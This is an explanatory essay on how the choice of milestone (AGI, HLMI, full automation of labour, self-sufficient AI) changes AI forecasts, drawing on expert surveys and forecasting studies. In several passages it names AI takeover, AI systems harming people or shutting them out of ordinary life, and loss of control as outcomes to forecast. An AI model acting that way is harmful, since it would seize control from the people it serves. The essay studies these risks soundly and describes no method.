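# Choosing milestones for AI forecasts: which events to track for takeover risk and for other questions

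## What is a forecasting milestone, and what is it for?

A forecasting milestone is a defined event whose date or probability people try to predict, usually because the event bears on something larger. The most common milestone in forecasts about advanced AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), but two people who both predict "AGI by 2030" may mean quite different events. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, told an audience at Stanford in mid-2026 that AGI would come "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". Gary Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) compares this forecast with remarks Hassabis made at Davos in January, when he said AGI would need all the cognitive abilities humans have, including the ability to propose a new theory of physics as Einstein did, and human skill at controlling a body. Someone else might give the same date but use the definition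 in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that definition without ever proposing new physics. If such a system appeared in 2030, it would fulfil the second person's forecast but not Hassabis's.

The term AGI has never had one settled meaning. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, quotes a 1997 definition that covers systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2023 Google DeepMind split AGI into five levels. People now disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that it had, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought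 so too. Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A month later Demis Hassabis put AGI two to three years away, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Some of this disagreement may be about what the systems can do, but nobody can tell how much until each speaker says which event they mean by AGI.

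A usable forecast needs more than a date. It starts from an *ultimate question*, which is what the forecaster wants to know in the end, such as whether AI systems will take over the world or whether a twenty-year-old should train as an accountant. These questions are often too vague to forecast directly, or their answers come too late to help. So the forecaster picks a milestone that bears on the question, such as the first AI system able to do everything an accountant does. *Resolution criteria* are the written rules for deciding whether and when the world has reached the milestone. *Lead time* is the interval between the milestone and the outcome it should warn of. If firms begin to lay off accountants three years after the first such system appears, a student who watches for it gets three years' notice.

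Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, call milestones "forecasting targets". They want targets that observers can evaluate unambiguously and that give decision makers useful information. They polled a small group of experts on what the field should work on. The seven who rated the importance of finding clear and effective targets gave it an average of 4.29 out of 5, the second-highest score among 29 methods.

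A great deal of money once depended on the resolution criteria for AGI in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the definition changed. The first definition, from OpenAI's charter, contained no test. A 2023 agreement, which the press described a year later, set a financial test under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts was to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026, the companies announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technological progress, and Willison concludes that the clause is dead. The contract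 had continued to use the term AGI even as the event it referred to changed. A hugely popular product with unremarkable capabilities could pass the profit test without coming near the charter's definition, and a panel might accept a system that had not yet earned any money.

### Reading a forecast

Careful forecasters spread their probability over many dates. The *median* is the date by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of happening. An *80% interval* usually runs from the date by which they give it a 10% chance to the date by which they give it a 90% chance.

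Forecasts with the same median can imply different risks. If two forecasters both give a median of 2035, one might have an 80% interval of 2031 to 2042 and the other 2028 to 2080. Someone whose preparations will take until 2031 can accept the first forecast's one-in-ten chance of being late. The chance is higher on the second forecast, which already reaches one in ten by 2028. Hassabis attached no probability to his range of "plus or minus a year", so an arrival in 2033 might mean that he was badly wrong or only slightly unlucky.

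For example, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems have enough chips, power and robots to keep going if every human died. Cotra is a researcher at METR, and Lee writes about technology for the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, puts his median at 50 years, and allows a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

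Lee's median of 50 years doesn't show his confidence that self-sufficient AI won't arrive soon or his doubt that it will arrive at all. His 80% interval starts more than 20 years from now, and it has no end date if he gives "never" a probability above 10%. His forecast has no average arrival date, because some of the probability is on "never". That probability also makes his median later. If it is 15%, then among the futures in which self-sufficient AI does arrive, the median date is when his overall probability reaches 42.5%, which is sooner than 50 years.

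Forecasters can also fix the date and vary the event. In her forecasts for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, Cotra gave a 10% chance to the near-full automation of AI research and development, 5% to AI that outdoes the top human experts, 2.5% to self-sufficient AI and 0.5% to an unrecoverable loss of control. The highest of these probabilities is twenty times the lowest, yet a journalist could honestly report any of them as her probability of "advanced AI" in 2026.

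### Timing, severity and mechanism

Which of those numbers matters depends on what the reader wants to find out. In a January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence about whether AGI was already here, Cotra wrote, "You want to forecast different milestones for different purposes." Cotra also wrote the 2020 report on "biological anchors", which estimated when computing power would suffice for advanced AI by comparison with the human brain and became one of the most influential forecasting models in the field. In the post, she wrote that her own purpose is to learn whether AI systems could take over the world, and that she tries to avoid the term AGI because it is so easy to water down.

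People forecast AI milestones for at least three purposes. One is *timing*, or estimating how long there is to act. For example, if a government needs four years to build an agency that can inspect AI companies, does it have to start this year? The milestone for such a question has to come before the danger by at least the time the work takes. The early end of the distribution of forecast dates also matters more than the median here, since an agency that opens on the median date has a 50% chance of opening too late.

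*Severity* concerns how large the effects would be. One severity question is whether the economy would grow by 3% a year or by 30% if AI could do all remote office work. Two people can agree on the date of AGI and still disagree widely about this. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan...* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Cotra described people who have stopped caring much whether AGI comes in the next few years, because they expect the next 25 or 50 years to go roughly like the last 25 or 50 either way. She thinks there is a pretty good chance that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. In its heading for this part of the interview, 80,000 Hours called this a "1,000-fold disagreement" about economic growth.

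One common milestone, *transformative AI*, includes severity in its definition. It means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy proposed this definition in 2016, and forecasters often turn it into something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The definition avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but it combines two uncertainties in one number. A forecaster who gives transformative AI a 30% chance by 2040 may doubt that the technology will be ready, or may expect it in 2032 and doubt that it will change the economy so much. Readers can't tell which unless the forecaster gives a separate date for the capability.

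*Mechanism* questions are about how an outcome would happen, such as "If AI systems set out to kill everyone, would they first need robots that could keep the power stations running?" The outcome behind this question is *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. Takeover is a poor milestone because it gives no advance warning. Cotra also finds it confusing to forecast directly, partly because people disagree about what would count. For example, AI systems might hold firm control while still relying on humans for physical work. Forecasters who care about takeover therefore look for earlier events, which they can only choose once they have some account of how takeover would happen.

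### Capability, deployment and social change

Even once its purpose is settled, a milestone can mark different stages in the life of a technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, distinguishes three. The capability stage begins when the first system has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people have built the capability into widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when the capability measurably affects things like productivity, jobs or national security at scale. Language models wrote most of the report's text, and the human authors directed, checked and revised it. This matters little for the three stages, since a reader can test the distinction on any technology.

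Suppose that in March 2029 staff at an AI company begin to suspect that their newest system can do all remote office work, meaning every job a person could do from a laptop at home. They can't be sure, because benchmark tests cover narrow tasks and the claim is very broad. For legal and commercial reasons, the company keeps the system to itself for a year. By the end of 2031, insurers, banks and ministries use it every day. Employment and productivity statistics don't clearly move until 2034. Anyone who forecast this capability "by 2030" would be right if they meant its existence, about a year early if they meant deployment, and four years early if they meant a visible change in the economy.

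The RAND paper gives a similar pair of forecasts. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct, because computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the third.

People disagree about how far apart the stages are. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after the first factories adopted electric power. Sarma and colleagues give reasons AI might spread faster: companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and very capable AI might help with its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because trying a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a firm's work around one, and the slow part of electrification came after adoption had begun.

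Cotra and Lee differ on the same point when the work is physical. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype of a humanoid robot with human abilities and the hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots that could replace people. He points to Waymo, whose self-driving cars work but will need years to provide most taxi rides. Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence about the AI industry, doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption by more than a couple of years once the raw capability exists. Her reason is that AI companies are already automating their own work as fast as they can. Both could be right about their own cases. Remote office work needs no new robots, so the delay between capability and adoption there may be closer to Cotra's figure, although most offices change more slowly than an AI company.

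The stage also determines who gets a warning. In the invented example, a labour ministry that hears of the new system in March 2029 has about five years before the statistics change. A security official may have no warning, because a dangerous capability can do harm while the system is still used only inside the company. Sarma and colleagues therefore want safety measures tied to capabilities, while labour and education policy can wait for economic effects.

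Specialists have not agreed on which stage to forecast or on how much the choice matters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts to rate the importance of the question of whether to focus on capabilities or on impact. It received 3.42 out of 5, which was below average, and its scores varied more than those of all but one of the other questions. Only nine people rated it, so this is weak evidence. The choice seemed to matter in policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, where participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

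## How much does a forecast change when the milestone changes?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about two milestones that sound almost the same. On average, they gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave the same chance that by 2116 machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. This small change of milestone moved the forecast by 69 years.

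### Tasks and occupations

The 2,778 respondents had all published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Not everyone saw every question, so 1,714 people dated the tasks milestone and 774 dated the occupations milestone. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves for each milestone. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. These dates are the medians of a combined forecast, not the middle dates among the researchers' own answers.

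Only about 15% of the people invited to take part in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) did so. One reader worried in a comment that researchers who don't think much about AI risk never opened the survey. Grace and colleagues checked for this sort of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. A skewed sample would distort either date alone more than the comparison between them, since both questions went to the same pool of researchers.

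In the survey, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and *full automation of labour* arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

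Sarma and colleagues overlook that instruction when they describe full automation of labour as a milestone that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The survey asked only about capability for both milestones. If full automation had included deployment, the 69-year gap between them would mostly be the time that firms need to install the machines, and it would not be odd. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some respondents may have made the same mistake and answered about adoption, "contrary to the question wording".

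If both questions are about capability, the gap is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, including deciding which task to do next, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than HLMI.

Another answer in the same survey counts against a real 69-year wait. Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans at all professions 30 years after HLMI, and the median answer was 60%. Such AI would come close to full automation of labour, which requires only that the machines also be cheaper than people.

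Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what explains the gap. They say that if both questions refer to the same event, the gap would seem to be a *framing effect*, meaning that people gave different answers because of how the question was put. However, the questions also had different lead-ins. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before dating full automation of labour, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Trying to imagine a robot surgeon might well lead someone to give a later date for full automation. Grace and colleagues add in the preprint that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The survey can't separate these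 explanations, because the wording and the lead-ins changed together. Framing in this broad sense probably accounts for most of the gap, but this isn't settled.

The gap has appeared in every round of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported it for the 2016 round. AI Impacts, the research project led by Katja Grace that runs the series, published the latest round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026. In the table below, the dates for that round come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and those for earlier rounds come from Grace and colleagues.

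| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The researchers gave the newest dates in December 2024, about 21 months before publication, and only 10% of those invited replied. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors also think staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used to find participants.

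The size of the gap also depends on which probability a reader plans around. In the 2023 round, HLMI reached a 10% chance in 2027 and full automation of labour reached it in 2037. The choice between these milestones therefore shifts the date by ten years for a cautious planner who wants to be ready by the 10% date, and by 69 years for someone who plans around the median.

### Format, timing and respondents

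The wording of a question can change a forecast a lot, even when the milestone's definition stays the same. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years ("In how many years will there be a 50% chance of HLMI?"). The other half were given years and asked for probabilities ("How likely is HLMI within 20 years?"). The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 10 to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues give for the effect of framing within one definition. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which produced the headline date of 2047.

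The date also depends on who answers and when. Respondents who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the combined HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. The dates for the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. This difference suggests that a good part of the 13-year shift was a change of mood about a distant and rather vague event.

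### Asking for several levels at once

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) tried to avoid disputed terms in an earlier survey, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. They approached people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and got 164 complete responses. They wanted dates for transformative AI, defined as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, but used neither that term nor "AGI" in the questions. Instead, they asked when AI systems would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are currently paid for, at least as well as a typical human.

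The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI systems would collectively be able to do half of those tasks within 10 years, 90% of them within 25 years and 99% of them within 50 years. The wait for 99% of the tasks was therefore five times as long as the wait for half. For questions about one broadly capable system, the median rose to 32.5 years for 90% of the tasks but was still 50 years for 99%.

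These answers come in a sensible order, with later dates for harder targets, unlike the answers about tasks and occupations in the Grace survey. That may be because the same people answered all the questions, on pages that went from 50% to 99%, which made the order easy to see. This layout helps people answer consistently, but it doesn't make their answers accurate. Metaculus, a forecasting website, also separates levels, with one question for weak AGI and another for a stronger form.

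Very late answers had a large effect on some of the results. Fifteen people gave dates for the 99% levels so remote that the researchers counted them as "never", while only five did so for the 50% level. For a single system able to do 99% of tasks, the median wait was 50 years but the mean was 106. A journalist could therefore report a date in the 2060s by using the median or one in the 2120s by using the mean.

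People at the Prague conference, which was devoted to human-level AI, gave earlier dates with less uncertainty than people at the two general conferences. This is unsurprising, since people who think human-level AI is centuries away are unlikely to attend a conference about it.

### Forecasts from 2026

More recent forecasts show the same sensitivity over shorter periods. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, and puts many of the same questions to the public and to *superforecasters*, generalists with a strong record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which the AI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists.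 Assuming this happens, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters 2047.

The assumption is easy to miss. An expert who gave those two answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), so their median without the assumption would be later than 2050.

The same groups also forecast a much narrower milestone, based on METR's measure of how long a software task AI systems can handle. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to do it. The median expert expected a model to succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030, 20 years before the experts' median date for AGI. The median superforecaster expected it by 2028.

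Some of the panel's questions invite a different mistake because they ask what share of the panel will hold a view at a later date. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, the Institute had to reword one such result. The average expert thought that in 2030, 23% of panellists would say that a scenario of rapid AI progress best matched events, but the Institute's report had at first given 23% as the probability of that scenario. Someone who is sure that progress will be slow might still expect 23% of their colleagues to disagree.

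Ajeya Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". Her example is her own definition of the full automation of AI research and development, under which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary". A forecaster who required no slowdown at all would give a later date for what sounds like the same event. In the same post, Cotra splits automation into six milestones.

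Proportionally, these effects are fairly similar to the older ones. Counted from 2023, the 2047 and 2116 dates were 24 and 93 years away, so changing the milestone from tasks to occupations nearly quadrupled the wait. If Cotra is right, a forecast of three years might become six or nine. A difference of three to six years is much smaller than 69, but it might matter far more in practice. The government in the earlier example, which needs four years to set up an inspection agency, would be too late if the median forecast were three years, but would have time to spare if it were six or nine.

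### Why the gap between two medians is not the median gap

Subtracting a forecaster's date for one milestone from their date for a later one can give a badly wrong estimate of the expected wait between them. Suppose a forecaster considers five futures equally likely. In each, AI becomes able to do all AI research and later becomes able to do every job.

| Future | Years until AI can do all AI research | Years until AI can do every job | Wait between them |
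|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| E | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| **Median** | **5** | **9** | **1** |
| **Mean** | **7.6** | **11** | **3.4** |

The median time until AI research is automated is 5 years, and the median time until every job is automated is 9 years, a difference of four years. But the wait between the two milestones is only one year in three of the five futures (A, B and D), so the median wait is one year. Subtracting the medians gives the wait in future C, which is unusually long. A ministry that planned on a four-year wait would have only one year in most of the futures.

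Means don't have this problem, since the mean wait of 3.4 years equals the difference between the means of 7.6 and 11. But a forecast that puts some probability on "never", like Timothy B. Lee's, has no mean to use. The mean wait would also mislead the ministry in this example, because futures C and E account for most of it.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose AI automates AI research in 1, 5 or 6 years, with equal chances, and every other job 5, 1 or 5 years after that, respectively. The medians are 5 and 6 years, only one year apart, but the median wait between the two milestones is five years. A reader who has only the two medians can't tell which kind of case this is.

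Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecast two milestones on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 (episode *Ryan Greenblatt*). He expects full automation of AI research and development in about 2030 or 2031, and his median for AI that beats all humans on the job is around 2033. Yet he said that if he saw full automation of AI research, he would expect the second milestone "probably within a year". He noticed the apparent conflict and explained that the gap between his two median dates is longer than his median estimate of the gap.

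A small minority of slow futures is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the automation of AI research a 50% chance by the end of 2031 and a 56% chance by the end of 2032. They think AI that can do every job would follow one year later in 90% of futures and decades later in the other 10%. The chance of such AI is then 45% by the end of 2032 (90% of 50%) and about 50% by the end of 2033 (90% of 56%). The medians are therefore two years apart, even though the wait is one year in most futures.

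Greenblatt expects a short wait because he thinks AI systems doing AI research would speed up their own improvement. His median guess is that they would make four or five years' worth of progress in one year. Someone who rejected that argument could accept his date for the automation of AI research and still expect a wait of decades. Asking forecasters directly about the wait is a better way to find out which view they hold, and Grace and colleagues did this for a different pair of milestones. The median researcher gave only a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist two years after HLMI.

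### Disagreement under a fixed definition

Clearer definitions won't make forecasters agree. Sarma and colleagues conclude that people disagree substantially even when they use the same definition, work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

An October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, which the Romanian site Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, gives some idea of how much forecasts vary. The poll defined AGI for all respondents as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% said such a system already exists, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and 4% thought it impossible. The sample is small, and respondents may have interpreted "wide range" very differently.

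More detailed descriptions don't remove the disagreement either. A team around the economist Ezra Karger showed three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 to economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public, and asked how likely each one was. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the groups gave fairly similar answers overall, but people within each group disagreed widely.

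When groups of forecasters differ, which group expects faster progress can depend on the milestone. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, while superforecasters gave 8%. But on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, superforecasters gave earlier dates than specialists for both AGI and eight-hour software tasks. The specialists in the two studies were different people, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a reason to name the event when calling any group "bullish".

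Some of these disagreements are about how the world works. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, and Greenblatt discussed the same event, a burst of progress after AI takes over AI research. Patel has long doubted it because he thinks the need for computing power and data from human experts would hold progress back. Greenblatt thinks AI research suits AI systems unusually well, since they can check their results and improve by many small steps. Where people work may also affect their views. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies.

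Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

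## What makes an intermediate event worth tracking?

Slightly changing the milestone can move a forecast by decades, so forecasters need criteria for choosing one. A good milestone bears on the ultimate question, is clearly defined and is reasonably easy to forecast. It also matters whether its date depends only on AI systems or also on the rest of the world. Few milestones do well on all these criteria, and the famous ones do rather badly.

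### Faults in the familiar milestones

It was easy to forecast when a program would overtake Garry Kasparov at chess, but knowing the date in advance would have been almost no help in predicting when machines would reason well about anything else. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that it would happen in 1997. Chess had once looked like a good test of whether machines could think, because playing well seemed to need reasoning and anyone could check who had won, but the programs won by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

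Exams have the same weakness, because an AI can have one skill without the others that usually go with it in people. A person who passes the bar exam can usually learn to practise law. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could also pass the exam, but it had no lasting memory and sometimes invented facts, so nobody could have safely left it in charge of a case.

Real paid work is harder to fake, but progress on it is hard to measure because the mix of jobs changes as AI improves. One possible milestone is an AI system that can complete half the jobs on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, without help. Once AI can design a logo for pennies, customers stop posting logo jobs. The remaining jobs are the ones AI can't do, so the measured share may not rise even as the systems improve.

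A fluke can also meet a milestone of the form "the first AI to do X". In 1984 a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of poems, stories and imagined conversations by a program called Racter. It would have met the milestone "the first book by an AI", even though much of it was nonsense and people were interested because a computer had written it.

Besides having many definitions, AGI is a problematic milestone because generality isn't really what most forecasters care about. DeepMind's 2022 system Gato could caption pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but hardly anyone thought it was AGI, because it did few of these things very well. A system that could only design viruses would be far more important than Gato, despite being far less general.

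Transformative AI was originally defined as AI that "precipitates" a transition as large as the industrial revolution, but "precipitates" is ambiguous. Suppose that the AI systems of 2028 would take ten years to bring about such a transition if AI progress then stopped, while those of 2029 would take only one. The 2029 systems would bring it about first, so they would precipitate the transition. If the 2028 systems don't count as transformative, the definition excludes systems that could have transformed the world. If they do count, transformative AI might already exist, since some forecasters believe that today's systems would eventually transform the economy without further progress.

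Forecasting the date of transformative AI also requires predicting laws, investment and wars, which is extra work for someone who only wants to know when a dangerous system could exist.

High-level machine intelligence is clearer, but it comes too late for many purposes. It requires machines to beat human workers at *every* task, so a single task that is hard to automate can delay it. AI systems that could do everything except repair old plumbing might already have automated most of the economy or taken control of it. By then, people trying to reduce the risk might have passed their point of no return, the date after which they can do little about it.

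Some milestones are easier to forecast because a method fits them. Cotra's biological anchors suit questions about human-like abilities, and models of economic growth suit questions about output, but neither would help much with the other's question. Forecasters also need to know what to assume. One may give a later date than another only because she expects governments to slow AI down, or because she has adjusted her view towards her colleagues'. Careful survey designers tell respondents how to treat government slowdowns and colleagues' views, and whether to assume that no catastrophe comes first.

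### Rigour against relevance

Clear definitions limit what forecasters can ask. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) quotes a warning from Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and J. Peter Scoblic that "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions". Tetlock is a psychologist who co-founded a team that won a forecasting tournament run by American intelligence.

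The question writers for *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study of AI risk, repeatedly had to turn events that are hard to observe into clear forecasting questions. One expert suggested watching for AI that is advanced, able to plan and strategically aware, as the researcher Joe Carlsmith defines these terms. No instrument can detect such AI, so the writers asked instead whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that it existed, with a panel to decide if he was unavailable. This question can be resolved, but it requires forecasters to predict Carlsmith's judgment as well as progress in AI.

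Another milestone was AI systems shutting many people out of ordinary life. The final version lists thresholds, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. If AI systems froze the assets of 0.9% and met no other threshold, the milestone would not count as reached, although the event would be nearly as alarming.

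Forecasters can keep a big question while admitting that it is imprecise. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council", whose members would use their judgement where no other source could settle the answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal Tetlock worked on, relies on reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict each other's judgements. This method lets them be scored without waiting until 2100, but it could also reward them for sharing the same mistake.

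Tetlock's other answer was to replace one big question with a cluster of small ones that have clear answers. Page and colleagues tried a simple version of this at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They began with three scenarios for 2025, which differed in the level of tension between America and China and the strength of the AI industry. They broke each scenario into near-term trends and found statistics for each trend. For rising tension, they used trade, visas for Chinese nationals, American opinion of China and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.

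Page and colleagues then compared two predictions for each statistic. One extended the historical trend, and the other came from Foretell, a forecasting site with about 1,000 registered users, mostly graduate students. The crowd expected American trade with China to be $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the trend. They divided this shortfall by the width of the trend's margin of error, $156 billion, and got a "trend departure" of 0.9. The other three measures of tension scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.6. With half the weight on trade and little on the airspace incursions, the average would have been 0.8.

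The scores show where the crowd expected a break with the past, but not how much a fall in trade should change anyone's mind about which scenario is coming. The statistics also overlap, since a pandemic could cut both trade and visas without any change in relations between the two governments. Page and colleagues chose not to combine the trends into a score for each scenario, because they thought this would magnify errors without adding insight. A March 2021 post on the Foretell blog reported that the crowd was beating the historical projections in early results. That is evidence of the crowd's accuracy on the small questions, but how they bear on the big one is still a matter of judgement.

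### How much would a forecaster learn?

To work out how informative a milestone is, a forecaster needs three numbers: the probability *m* that it happens by a set date, the probability *p1* of the ultimate outcome if it does, and the probability *p0* of the outcome if it doesn't.

A common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is its *variance*, the probability of yes times the probability of no. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero when the answer is certain. For someone who gives AI takeover a 10% chance, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09.

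Suppose that some milestone has a 50% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, this person will raise the 10% to 15%, and otherwise they will lower it to 5%. The variance will then be either 0.1275 or 0.0475, which average 0.0875. So finding out whether the milestone happened will reduce the variance by 0.0025 on average. Their uncertainty would grow if the milestone happened, since 15% is closer to 50% than 10% is, but it would shrink by more if the milestone didn't happen.

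The general formula for the expected fall in variance is:

*m*(1 − *m*)(*p1* − *p0*)²

Today's forecast must be the average of the two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. Otherwise the forecaster would already expect to move in one direction and should move now. Once the milestone's date passes, the forecaster knows which later forecast applies, which removes part of today's uncertainty. The part removed is the average squared distance between today's forecast and the later one. If the milestone happens, the forecast rises by (1 − *m*) times the gap between *p1* and *p0*. If it doesn't, the forecast falls by *m* times the gap. Squaring these two moves, weighting them by *m* and 1 − *m*, and adding them gives the formula.

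The table compares this milestone with a much more dramatic one for the same forecaster.

| | Ordinary milestone | Dramatic milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens by 2030 (*m*) | 50% | 0.5% |
| Chance of takeover if it happens (*p1*) | 15% | 60% |
| Chance of takeover if it doesn't (*p0*) | 5% | about 9.75% |
| Expected fall in variance | 0.0025 | about 0.0013 |
| Share of the original variance | 2.8% | 1.4% |

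The dramatic event would raise the forecast from 10% to 60%, but it has only a 1 in 200 chance of happening by 2030. If it doesn't happen, the forecast will fall only to about 9.75%. The forecaster can expect to learn about twice as much from the ordinary milestone.

### Asking experts for better milestones

McCaslin and colleagues used a closely related measure to test whether interviews could produce better forecasting questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their answer, usually at three successive dates. In order, these events form a *conditional tree*, whose branches show how later probabilities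 change depending on whether an earlier event happens.

The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, who on average gave extinction a 0.25% chance, spent about a minute on each. The researchers put the more promising questions, along with two picked at random from the low scorers, into longer surveys with about 20 minutes per question. In the end, they compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

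They measured uncertainty by entropy instead of variance, and expressed each score as a percentage of what someone would learn by being told outright whether AI will cause extinction. On this scale the two invented milestones above would score about 4.5% and 1.2%. Here are some of the superforecasters' average scores:

| Milestone | Source | Average chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the world's response fails to reduce the risk | Interviews | 6% | 6.34% |
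| AI systems keep many people from their money, voting or moving freely by 2030 | Interviews | 16% | 3.55% |
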